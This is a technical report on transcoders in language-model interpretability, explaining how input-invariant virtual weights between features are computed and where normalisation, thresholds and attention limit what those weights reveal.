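# Input-invariant weights between transcoder features and what they show about a language model's circuits

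## What is a transcoder, and why look for connections that hold for every input?

A transcoder is a neural network trained to imitate one component of a language model, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP). It takes the same input as the MLP and computes nearly the same output, but it has a very large number of units, only a few of which are active at any moment. Many of these units respond to something a person can name, such as Polish surnames or semicolons inside a citation. Transcoders are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a model does from its internal computation.

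With transcoders, unlike similar tools, the direct effect of one unit on a later one depends on a fixed number that anyone can calculate from the trained weights without running the model. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) called such numbers input-invariant in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Together, these numbers might form a map of the model's workings that covers every text it could receive, not only the texts someone has tested.

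### How a transformer passes information along

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, its embedding. A stack of layers then updates the vector at every token position, and from the final vector the model computes a score (a logit) for each token that might come next. The running vector at a position is the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice, first through attention and then through its MLP. Leaving out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the two additions at layer $\ell$ as

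$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Layers only ever add, so the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus the sum of everything that earlier layers have contributed.

An attention layer consists of several heads. Each head carries information from the stream at one position to the stream at another, using weights that depend on the text. These weights are called the attention pattern. The MLP works on each position separately, taking the vector $x$ at that position and returning $W_2\,\sigma(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. The classic choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The entries of $\sigma(W_1x+b_1)$ are the MLP's neurons.

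Because the residual stream is a sum, we can measure how strongly a later component reads what an earlier one wrote, however many layers lie between them. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) multiplied the output weights of the earlier layer by the input weights of the later one and called the product a virtual weight. The rest of this report builds on this idea. But they lacked a good set of units to connect. They had much less success with MLPs, so they worked mostly on toy models without MLP layers. The obvious units inside an MLP are its neurons, which are hard to interpret.

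### Neurons, superposition and features

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to Korean text, HTTP requests, English dialogue and academic citations. Neurons like this, which respond to unrelated kinds of input, are called polysemantic. A researcher learns little from knowing that one of them is active, and even less from the weight between two of them.

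The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained toy networks to store five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were always present, the network stored only the two most important. When each was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, and when each was absent from 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

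Overlapping directions interfere by picking up some of each other's signal. But properties that are rarely present seldom occur together, and a nonlinearity can filter out much of the remaining interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest case, in which two sparse properties share a single dimension. A decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly as they become sparser, while any purely linear decoder leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained.

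If the superposition hypothesis is correct, researchers should look for directions rather than neurons, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one way to find them. It is a network with one wide hidden layer that learns to rebuild a vector of activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Bricken and colleagues used one to decompose 512 neurons into 4,096 units that were easier to interpret than the neurons. These learned units are called features. In this report, "feature" always means a learned unit of this kind, which may or may not be a unit in the model's own computation.

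### Why features on either side of an MLP have no fixed connection

Take one SAE feature just before an MLP and another just after it. How strongly does the first drive the second? A standard measure multiplies the first feature's activation $z$ by the gradient of the second feature's activation $z'$ with respect to it. The effect has to pass through the MLP's output $y$, so Dunefsky and colleagues expand the measure as

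$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}.$$

The last factor is the problem because it depends on the input. If $d$ is the first feature's direction and the MLP uses ReLU, that factor equals $W_2\,D(x)\,W_1 d$, where $D(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is active on input $x$ and a 0 for each of the others. Which neurons are active depends on everything else in the residual stream.

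Even with a single neuron, the strength of the connection from a feature can depend on the input. Suppose the neuron's output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(p+q-1)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the strengths of two features. When $p=0.5$ and $q=0$, the neuron is off and a small increase in $p$ changes nothing, so the gradient from $p$ is 0. When $p=0.5$ and $q=1$, the neuron is on and the same increase raises the output by the same amount, so the gradient is 1. A real MLP has thousands of neurons, and a typical SAE feature involves many of them, so the connection strength between two features is different on each input.

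Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate this drawback with an imagined experiment. A researcher wants to know what activates a certain feature after the MLP. Patching, which means altering an internal activation and watching what changes downstream, reveals that a feature for Polish last names matters a good deal on one prompt. The experiment doesn't show whether a feature for English last names would have had the same effect, or whether the Polish-surname feature is active in some texts where the later feature stays off. Averaging the results over a thousand prompts helps only partly. A link that is always of middling strength can have the same average as one that is strong half the time and absent otherwise, and the average doesn't show what mattered on any particular prompt.

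### The transcoder

The remedy is to replace the MLP instead of describing the activations on either side of it. A transcoder takes the MLP's input $x$ and computes

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Each feature $i$ has two vectors. Its encoder vector, row $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, determines how active the feature is on a given input. Its decoder vector, column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, is what the feature adds to the output, scaled by that activation. Training minimises

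$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x)-\mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert z(x)\rVert_1 .$$

The first term trains the transcoder to match the MLP's output, the second encourages it to use few active features, and $\lambda_1$ controls the trade-off between them. An SAE differs only in that it learns to reproduce its own input instead of the MLP's output for that input.

This small change removes the obstacle because the nonlinearity now sits inside individual features instead of between them. One feature's decoder connects directly to a later feature's encoder through the residual stream. Because the stream only adds, the strength of that connection depends only on the two vectors, not on the text. The researcher with the Polish-surname result could now list every earlier feature with a strong positive connection to the feature in question, including any for English surnames, and every earlier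 feature that suppresses it. The list would help the researcher choose which features to examine, but it would not settle when the feature fires, which also depends on which features are active together and on what arrives through attention.

Transcoder features seem to be no less interpretable than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random features of each kind from the same layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, without knowing which were which. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. They also substituted each tool's output into three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. At equal sparsity, the transcoders made the models' predictions no worse than the SAEs did, and often less so, though the researchers had tuned the learning rate only on transcoders.

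*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many features are close copies of single neurons, with encoder and decoder both pointing nearly the same way as the neuron's own weights. These copies make up a small part of most dictionaries, but in late layers they account for around half of all feature activity or more. Neurons also scored about as well as transcoder features for interpretability at their strongest activations and fell behind only at weaker ones. These results soften the claim that neurons are hopeless units. The features that do not match a neuron varied from one training run to the next and agreed poorly with how the MLP responds to small changes in its input. A weight between features describes the transcoder, and how well it also describes the model may therefore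 depend on which features it connects.

### Cross-layer transcoders

An ordinary transcoder covers one layer. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons to cover several. First, neighbouring layers may jointly compute one feature. Second, a feature that persists in the residual stream reappears in every layer's separate dictionary, which clutters circuit diagrams. In the paper's hypothetical example, three features that persist across a few layers become 13 when each layer has its own SAE.

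The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is one answer. Its features read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In the version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built in *Circuit Tracing*, with $x^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $\hat y^\ell$ for the reconstruction of that layer's MLP output $y^\ell$,

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

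JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and passes the rest unchanged. All layers train together, on the loss

$$\sum_\ell \lVert \hat y^\ell - y^\ell\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_\ell\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W^\ell_{\mathrm{dec},i}\rVert\,a_i^\ell\big),$$

where $W^\ell_{\mathrm{dec},i}$ joins all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors end to end. Since tanh levels off, the penalty comes close to counting active features. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained, for Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, had 30 million features.

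This design is attractive because it gives shorter circuits, but those circuits can leave out steps the model actually takes. Suppose the model computes B from A and then C from B. A CLT feature for A can skip B by writing C's contribution directly to the later layer, and the penalty favours the version with fewer active features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a Boolean toy model whose true circuit is known. The CLT matched the model's behaviour but replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. The evidence from real language models is still preliminary, but per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

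### From replacement model to attribution graph

A replacement model is a rough copy of a language model in which transcoders replace every MLP and attention is left unchanged. For an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues found that their best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, after they excluded easy cases that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence. Errors accumulate from layer to layer. To study a single prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model, which fixes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run and adds back, as a constant, whatever the transcoders failed to reconstruct. Its output on that prompt matches the original exactly, but only because it was constructed to do so, which is no evidence that the two models work the same way. To test whether they do, researchers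 have to change a feature in the original model and check that the effects are the ones the local replacement model predicts.

An attribution graph shows how the parts of this local copy affect one another. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the leftover errors and the candidate outputs. An edge gives the direct effect of one node on another, and the edges coming into a feature add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph, typically keeping a tenth of its nodes and losing about 20% of the behaviour it explains. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used graphs built from per-layer transcoders to study why the open model Qwen-3 14B continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an". The graph contained features for "accountant", a word the model had not yet written,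 and these fed into features that promote "an". When Hanna and Ameisen switched off planning features of this kind, the model got worse at choosing "an" where "an" was correct.

### One prompt or every context

The accountant graph explains one output on one prompt. It does not show which other features would promote "an", or whether the accountant features do so in every sentence where they are active. Barez and colleagues call this query-level work and compare it with an older approach, which looks for the components that carry out a given capability across a dataset of prompts. Claims from the older approach cover more prompts, but still only those in the dataset.

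The second aim is to describe the model's computation in all contexts. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a simple neural network, where the weight between two neurons in adjacent layers gives the direct influence of one on the other for every input. They want "global weights" to do the same for features. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* states this aim more boldly, as reading a network the way one reads a computer program.

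The two aims call for different evidence. An edge in an attribution graph represents an effect that occurred, at least in the local copy. A fixed weight between two features gives the direct effect that the first would have on the second if the first were active. The weight alone doesn't show whether the two are ever active together, and because so many features share one small stream, there are also large weights between features that are never active together.

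## How is the weight between two features computed, and what exactly stays fixed?

A virtual weight can connect two features that are never active together because its formula doesn't include their activations. Dunefsky and colleagues derive the formula from the facts that the residual stream is a sum and that a transcoder feature takes an inner product with it.

### From a sum to a fixed number

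Consider a target feature $t$ in the transcoder of layer $m$, with encoder vector $e_t$ and bias $b_t$. If $x$ is the vector that the layer's MLP receives at some token position, the feature's activation is

$$z_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_t), \qquad u_t = e_t\cdot x + b_t .$$

The quantity $u_t$ is the pre-activation. When it is positive, the ReLU leaves it unchanged, so we only need to explain $u_t$ to explain how active the feature is.

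Leaving normalisation aside for the moment, $x$ is the token's embedding $h_0$ plus everything that earlier attention layers and MLPs have added at that position. The inner product of a vector with a sum is the sum of the inner products, so

$$u_t = b_t + e_t\cdot h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{m} e_t\cdot \mathrm{Attn}_k + \sum_{k=1}^{m-1} e_t\cdot \mathrm{MLP}_k .$$

Nothing so far is approximate. The next step replaces one earlier MLP, say in layer $\ell$, with its transcoder. The transcoder's output is also a sum, this time of decoder vectors $d_i$ scaled by activations $z_i$, plus a constant bias:

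$$e_t\cdot\mathrm{MLP}_\ell \;\approx\; \sum_i z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_t) + e_t\cdot b_{\mathrm{dec}} .$$

The part of this that comes from a single source feature $s$ is

$$\underbrace{z_s}_{\text{depends on the input}}\times\underbrace{(d_s\cdot e_t)}_{\text{same for every input}} .$$

The second factor is the virtual weight. Multiplying the later layer's encoder matrix by the earlier layer's decoder matrix gives all the virtual weights between the two layers. The transcoders that Dunefsky and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small had 24,576 features per layer, so each pair of layers has about 600 million virtual weights.

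Suppose the stream has only three dimensions, the source's decoder is $(2, 0, 1)$ and the target's encoder is $(1, -1, 0.5)$. The weight is $2\cdot 1 + 0\cdot(-1) + 1\cdot 0.5 = 2.5$. The source adds 7.5 to the target's pre-activation in a text where the source's activation is 3, and 1 where it is 0.4.

The derivation is approximate because the transcoder doesn't reproduce the MLP's output exactly. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7% for their largest transcoder, the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The part of the output that the transcoder misses still reaches the target feature, but it has no fixed weight because it changes with the input. This gap can be smaller. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) repeat the derivation for models that process images. When they replaced all 12 MLPs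 in the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, its top-ranked label stayed the same 90.2% of the time. But they allowed 1,024 active features per layer, while the Haiku transcoder averaged 235 per token, and having more active features makes it easier to imitate an MLP well.

### When the source has several decoders

By the time a target in layer $\ell_t$ reads the stream, a CLT source in layer $\ell_s$ has written to it once in every layer from $\ell_s$ up to $\ell_t-1$, with a separate decoder each time. Ameisen and colleagues therefore add those decoders together before taking the inner product:

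$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} d_s^{\,\ell},\; e_t \Big\rangle .$$

The sum stops at layer $\ell_t - 1$ because the target reads its input before the source writes to the output of layer $\ell_t$.

Suppose the source in the example is in layer 3, with $(2,0,1)$ as its decoder for that layer and $(0,1,0)$ as a second decoder for layer 4. A target in layer 5 with the same encoder as before reads the sum $(2,1,1)$, so the weight falls to $2-1+0.5=1.5$ and an activation of 3 contributes 4.5 instead of 7.5. If the target fires only when its pre-activation exceeds 5, the source can no longer switch it on alone, and other inputs must add more than 0.5. A target in layer 4 with the same encoder would still have a weight of 2.5.

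A small CLT weight can mean that the source barely writes in any direction the target reads, or that it makes two strong contributions that cancel. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the separate decoders as well as the weight.

### Three kinds of path

The virtual weight covers only one of the ways in which a source can affect a target. Ameisen and colleagues distinguish three:

- A residual-direct path runs from the source's decoders through the residual stream to the target's encoder, at one token position.
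- An attention-direct path also passes through one or more attention heads on the way, which may carry it to a later position.
- An indirect path goes through at least one other feature.

An edge in an attribution graph combines the first two. To see why, follow the stream from the source's layer to the target's. At each layer, a contribution can stay where it is, which leaves the vector unchanged, or go through an attention head, which multiplies it by the head's matrix and by the attention weight on that prompt. Every sequence of such choices is a path, and with attention patterns frozen the edge is the sum over all of them. In exactly one path, the contribution stays in the stream at every layer, and its strength per unit of activation is $V_{st}$. Writing $R_{st}$ for all the others together, the edge is

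$$A_{s\to t} = z_s\,(V_{st} + R_{st}) .$$

$V_{st}$ is the same on every prompt, while $R_{st}$ varies. If the source and target are at different token positions, no residual-direct path connects them, so the edge is $z_s R_{st}$. Even at the same position, $R_{st}$ can be substantial, because a head can attend to the token it is updating. In a model with 12 heads per layer, two features three layers apart at the same position are connected by $13^3 = 2{,}197$ direct paths, only one of which is residual-direct. That count doesn't measure how strong each path is, but it gives some idea of how much a fixed weight leaves out. Attention-direct paths also have their own virtual weights, which the attention pattern rescales on each prompt.

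In the example, $V_{st}=1.5$ and the source's activation is 3. On one prompt, attention adds 0.2 per unit of activation, so the edge is $3\times(1.5+0.2)=5.1$ and the target fires. On another, attention subtracts 0.2 per unit, so the edge is $3\times(1.5-0.2)=3.9$ and the target stays off.

Indirect effects appear in the graph as chains of edges. Suppose the source also has a weight of 2 onto an intermediate feature, which has a weight of 0.5 onto the target. While the intermediate feature is active, each extra unit of source activation adds 2 to it and therefore 1 to the target. The source has no effect through this chain when the intermediate feature is well below its threshold. Multiplying virtual weights along a chain gives the correct indirect effect only on inputs where every intermediate feature is active.

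Which effects count as direct also depends on the transcoder. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaced them all with features in layer 1.

Papers use the term "virtual weight" in two senses. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses it for the whole prompt-specific factor, $V_{st}+R_{st}$, with everything frozen at its values on that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues use it in this sense when they define graph edges, but when they discuss global weights they mean the input-invariant term $V_{st}$ alone. Only this second sense supports claims about all inputs.

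### What "for every input" covers

The weight $V_{st}$ is calculated from parameters that stay fixed after training, so the fact that it is constant is not a discovery about the model. The useful claim is that on any input, including text nobody has tried, each unit of the source's activation adds $V_{st}$ to the target's pre-activation along the residual-direct path, before normalisation.

This claim follows from algebra, so experiments can do little to confirm it. Ameisen and colleagues make a similar point about attribution graphs. If a researcher suppresses a feature while holding attention fixed, the direct effect on the next feature is nearly guaranteed to match the graph, so the experiment mainly tests whether the effects further downstream match too.

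The additive form has consequences that hold across inputs. Ameisen and colleagues give an example from their study of addition. Suppose the two numbers in a sum contribute separately to a feature's pre-activation. Then the pre-activations for $1+4$ and $2+3$ have the same total as those for $1+3$ and $2+4$. If the feature fires on both $1+4$ and $2+3$, it must also fire on at least one of $1+3$ and $2+4$, neither of which equals 5. No feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in one step from separate contributions of the two numbers, so the model needs intermediate features. This argument doesn't require running a prompt, but it does assume that attention and normalisation treat the four sums alike.

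The source feature's activation, however, depends entirely on the input. Corrections such as ERA and TWERA are meant to supply this missing information using activation data.

The claim is also about the transcoder, and it applies to the original model only where the transcoder imitates the MLP well, which depends on the training data. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a transcoder with no error on its training distribution might have learned a different function from the MLP and be badly wrong on unusual text. Dunefsky and colleagues trained theirs on 60 million tokens of web text, in passages of 128 tokens. Their statement that the fixed term describes the MLP's behaviour "across all inputs" is too strong unless the transcoder remains accurate on all inputs, which they did not show.

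### Thresholds

The derivation assumed that the target feature was active. Near the point where the target switches on or off, the weight still gives the correct change in the target's pre-activation, but it doesn't reliably predict the change in activation.

Take a JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 5, and suppose its pre-activation is 6.5, of which 4.5 comes from the source in the example. If we remove that connection, the pre-activation drops to 2 and the feature switches off, so its activation falls by 6.5 and not by 4.5. Inhibition produces a larger discrepancy. If other inputs supply 7 and an inhibiting feature supplies $-4$, the target is off at 3. An estimate that counts only active targets gives the inhibiting connection no effect, yet removing it would raise the target's activation from 0 to 7. For this reason *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* passes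 the altered pre-activation through the nonlinearity again. With $w$ for the weight and $\theta$ for the JumpReLU function, the effect of a connection is

$$\Delta z_t = \theta(u_t) - \theta(u_t - z_s w) .$$

This is more accurate, but it no longer splits into a fixed part and an input-dependent part.

In some transcoders, even the threshold varies with the input. Ding and colleagues use a Top-k rule, which keeps the 1,024 largest pre-activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. The level a feature must reach therefore depends on how strongly the other features respond to the same input. Ding and colleagues say their factorisation holds only for target features that the rule selects on that input.

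### Normalisation

Before each attention layer and each MLP, most transformers rescale the residual stream. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, write the standard version, LayerNorm, as

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta ,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $x$, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. Subtracting the mean, multiplying by $\gamma$ and adding $\beta$ are all fixed operations that can be merged into the neighbouring weights. Dividing by $\sigma$ can't be, because $\sigma$ depends on everything in the stream. RMSNorm, a common variant, skips the mean but has the same problem.

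If $\tilde e_t$ is the target's encoder after this merging, the source's contribution becomes

$$z_s\,\frac{d_s\cdot\tilde e_t}{\sigma(x)} .$$

The numerator of the fraction is still a fixed weight, but the prompt now sets its scale. All the residual-direct inputs to a feature at one position have the same divisor, so their signs and sizes relative to one another stay the same. Their sizes relative to the threshold change, because the threshold does not rescale with them. The table applies the example weight of 1.5 and threshold of 5 to four invented inputs.

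| Source activation | Source's contribution before division | All other input before division | Divisor | Pre-activation | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 4.5 | off |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2 | 1 | 6.5 | on |
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 6 | on |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 3.25 | off |

The second and fourth rows have the same source activation, weight and other input, and only the divisor differs.

The divisor also tends to grow with depth, because in many models the length of the residual stream vector increases exponentially from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues observed this in their 18-layer research model. Even if the two virtual weights are equal, a vector written in layer 2 therefore has less effect on a feature in layer 15 than on one in layer 3. A model has to write old information again at a larger size to keep it readable. Comparing raw weights across targets at different depths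 is risky without correcting for the stream's growth.

On a single prompt, the usual remedy is to freeze the divisor, as in the local replacement model. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) still does this, freezing both attention patterns and LayerNorm divisors so that all direct effects are linear. Dunefsky and colleagues similarly multiply by a scaling constant, which they estimate by comparing the vector's length before and after normalisation.

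Freezing the divisor introduces an error in the source's estimated effect, because the source is part of the stream whose size sets the divisor. For simplicity, this example divides by the stream's length instead of its standard deviation. Suppose the stream without the source is $(-2,4,4)$, which has length 6. The source, with activation 3 and the single decoder $(2,0,1)$, adds $(6,0,3)$ and makes the stream $(4,4,7)$, which has length 9. The target's encoder $(1,-1,0.5)$ gives $3.5/9\approx0.39$ with the source present and $-4/6\approx-0.67$ without it, so the source's true effect is about 1.06. With the divisor frozen at 9, the estimate is $7.5/9\approx0.83$, roughly a fifth too low.

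Errors in a real model can be larger. Baroni and colleagues measured the direct effect of each attention head in GPT-2 small on the score of the correct next token, across 1,000 sequences. The estimate with frozen normalisation was off by an average of 49% of the true effect, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%. They tested only attention heads and the final normalisation before the output, so the 49% may not apply to pairs of features, but it does show that the approximation isn't harmless. When Ameisen and colleagues altered a feature in both the local replacement model and the original, the downstream changes pointed in similar directions but often differed greatly in size. They suspect that frozen normalisation contributes to this mismatch.

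A more thorough solution is to remove the divisor. Baroni and colleagues replaced $\sigma$ with a constant, its average value, in one normalisation block at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each replacement. They did this for all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. On a filtered test set, the loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparable model with LayerNorm, and the error in the frozen estimate fell to zero.

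The converted models are useful for studying fixed weights, but they differ somewhat from the originals, and Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using one as a stand-in for the other. On unfiltered text, the largest converted model failed so badly on a tiny fraction of the text that its average loss rose from 2.4 to 130, which is a problem for claims about every input. A later version of the paper has a narrower title, *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*.

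*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* avoids the issue by training a one-layer transformer with no normalisation or biases. Each path through that model is exactly a fixed product of matrices, apart from the transcoder's error and the attention patterns. Even so, the fixed weights into a feature can be misleading about when it fires.

One feature in this model is strongly active only on newlines, mostly in repetitive blocks of code. Its largest positive direct weights come from token positions, so ranking the weights by size would wrongly suggest that the feature detects position. The weight from the newline token is small, and the strongest negative weights come from other whitespace tokens. The researchers found that the direct input from position almost exactly cancels the position information arriving through attention, and that together they never supply more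 than about 30% of what the feature needs to fire. Attention input from the surrounding code activates the feature, and this input is about as strong at other whitespace tokens as at newlines. The negative weights raise the amount of attention input that those other tokens would need, so only newlines reach the threshold.

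## What happens to fixed weights when information passes through attention?

The newline feature gets its decisive input from other positions. Only attention can carry information between positions, so the weight between a decoder and an encoder can't capture that input. But part of an attention head's computation is linear, and that part has its own fixed weights.

An attention head uses two matrices. The output-value (OV) matrix transforms what the head reads at one position before the head adds it at another. The query–key (QK) matrix determines the attention pattern, which is how much the head reads from each position. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah describes both as tables of connections between features. For example, he expects the OV table of a copying head to connect each feature that detects X to a feature that makes the model output X. He expects the table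 of a previous-token head to connect the same feature to one meaning "the previous token was X". He does not present these connections as measured results.

### One fixed weight per head

Let head $h$ read from position $p$ and write to position $q$, and let $A^h_{qp}$ be its attention weight, a number between 0 and 1. The attention weights at $q$ sum to 1 over all the positions the head can read. The head adds $\sum_p A^h_{qp} W^h_{OV}x_p$ to the residual stream at $q$. Dunefsky and colleagues take the inner product of this sum with the target's encoder $e_t$, as they did for MLPs. The contribution of position $p$ through this head is then

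$$A^h_{qp}\,\Big(\big(W^h_{OV}\big)^{\!\top} e_t\Big)\cdot x_p .$$

The vector $(W^h_{OV})^\top e_t$ works like a second encoder for the target. It is the direction in which the target reads other positions through head $h$, and it never changes. If a source feature $s$ is active at $p$, it has added $z_s d_s$ to the stream there, so its own contribution is

$$\underbrace{z_s\,A^h_{qp}}_{\text{depends on the input}}\times\underbrace{e_t^{\top}\, W^h_{OV}\, d_s}_{\text{same for every input}} .$$

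For a CLT, $d_s$ is the sum of the source feature's decoder vectors for the layers before the head's layer. Normalisation rescales the result, as it does for direct weights.

The decoder $(2,0,1)$ and encoder $(1,-1,0.5)$ from before have a direct weight of 2.5. Suppose a head's OV matrix copies the first coordinate of its input into the second coordinate of its output and sets the other output coordinates to zero. It turns $(2,0,1)$ into $(0,2,0)$, so the weight through this head is $-2$. The source excites the target directly but inhibits it through the head. With a source activation of 3, the head subtracts 0.6 from the target's pre-activation if the head's attention weight is 0.1, and 5.4 if it is 0.9.

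Attention weights and feature activations are never negative, so no prompt can reverse the sign of this contribution, and this source can never excite this target through this head. That conclusion doesn't extend to several heads together. If a second head has a weight of $+2$, the sign of their total contribution depends on which head attends more strongly to the source.

*Circuit Insights* (2025) uses connections between transcoder features to help generate explanations of those features automatically. It applies the same per-head formula to find which earlier tokens contributed to a feature's activation.

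### Counting the routes

The large number of heads is a problem. In a model with 26 layers of 8 heads each, information from a token's embedding can reach a feature in the last layer through any one of $26\times8=208$ heads, and each of these routes has its own fixed weight. It can also pass through two heads in different layers. There are 325 pairs of layers, each with 64 pairs of heads, which makes 20,800 two-head routes. Starting from a feature in the first layer's transcoder, there are slightly fewer routes, 200 through one head and 19,200 through two, because the transcoder comes after the first attention layer. If we allow any number of heads, the total number of routes from the embedding to the last layer is $9^{26}$, or about $6\times10^{24}$. These counts are arithmetic, not published measurements, and most of the routes may carry almost nothing.

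A two-head route still has a fixed weight, $e_t^\top W^{h_2}_{OV}W^{h_1}_{OV}d_s$. On a given prompt, the model scales it by $\sum_r A^{h_2}_{qr}A^{h_1}_{rp}$, a sum over all intermediate positions $r$ through which information can pass from the first head to the second.

Attention greatly increases the number of virtual weights, even in a very small model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* studies a one-layer transformer with 331 million virtual weights. The sizes it reports imply that about 59 million of these bypass attention, 168 million pass through the OV matrices of the model's four heads, and 105 million are QK weights.

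So a researcher needs a way to choose which heads to examine. For the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues first traced a single prompt, which led them to one head in layer 9, and then examined the fixed weights through that head. Ameisen and colleagues considered computing global weights through every head, but noted that these weights would be of little use without knowing where each head attends, and would miss effects that depend on several heads in sequence.

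A single head may also be the wrong unit of analysis. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders, whose features move between positions using a fixed blend of the attention patterns in one layer. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features looked harder to interpret. They also trained SAEs on what heads carry in two layers of an 18-layer model. One SAE covering both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate ones. They present this work as preliminary, but if they are right, the model often spreads one piece of information over several heads and layers, and the weight through any one head describes only part of the connection.

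### Why attention patterns resist the same treatment

OV weights describe what a head would move if it attended to a position. Whether it attends there depends on a score for each pair of positions. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) gives the score between the receiving position $q$ (the query) and the position $p$ that the head might read (the key) as

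$$\ell_{qp}=x_q^\top B\,x_p, \qquad B = W_Q^\top W_K .$$

The matrix $B$ is fixed. But the residual stream now enters twice, so the score is bilinear: it is linear in either stream only while the other stays the same. If we write each stream as a sum of features, the score includes the terms

$$\sum_i\sum_j z_i(q)\,z_j(p)\;\big(d_i^\top B\,d_j\big).$$

The factor in brackets is a fixed QK weight between a feature at the query position and a feature at the key position. It is multiplied by both features' activations, so it has no effect unless both are active. A feature therefore has no fixed effect on the attention score, because its effect depends on which features are active at the other position and how strongly.

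Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculate the two halves of this weight without running the model on any text. They multiply an SAE feature's decoder vector by a head's query matrix to find how the feature changes the query at its position, and by the key matrix to find how it changes the key that later positions' queries are compared with. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, features were most strongly involved in attention around the middle layers. These projections help identify features that may influence attention, but they cover only the next attention layer, and a feature's half of the weight doesn't show which other features will occur with it in a text.

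A head in the last layer of GPT-2 small can read from 11 earlier transcoders with 24,576 features each, so it has about 73 billion QK weights between transcoder features alone. Ameisen and colleagues call this a "quadratic explosion". Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which change the query and key transformations according to each token's position, so a pair of features has a different weight for each distance between the two tokens.

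Even a complete list of QK weights would give only attention scores. A softmax function turns these scores into attention weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so each position's weight depends on the scores of all the others. If a head can attend to two positions with scores of 2 and 0 (after the usual scaling), the first receives 88% of its attention. Adding a third position with a score of 4 would reduce that to 12%, although the first position's score hasn't changed. Whether a source feature reaches its target through a head can therefore depend on a token where neither feature is active.

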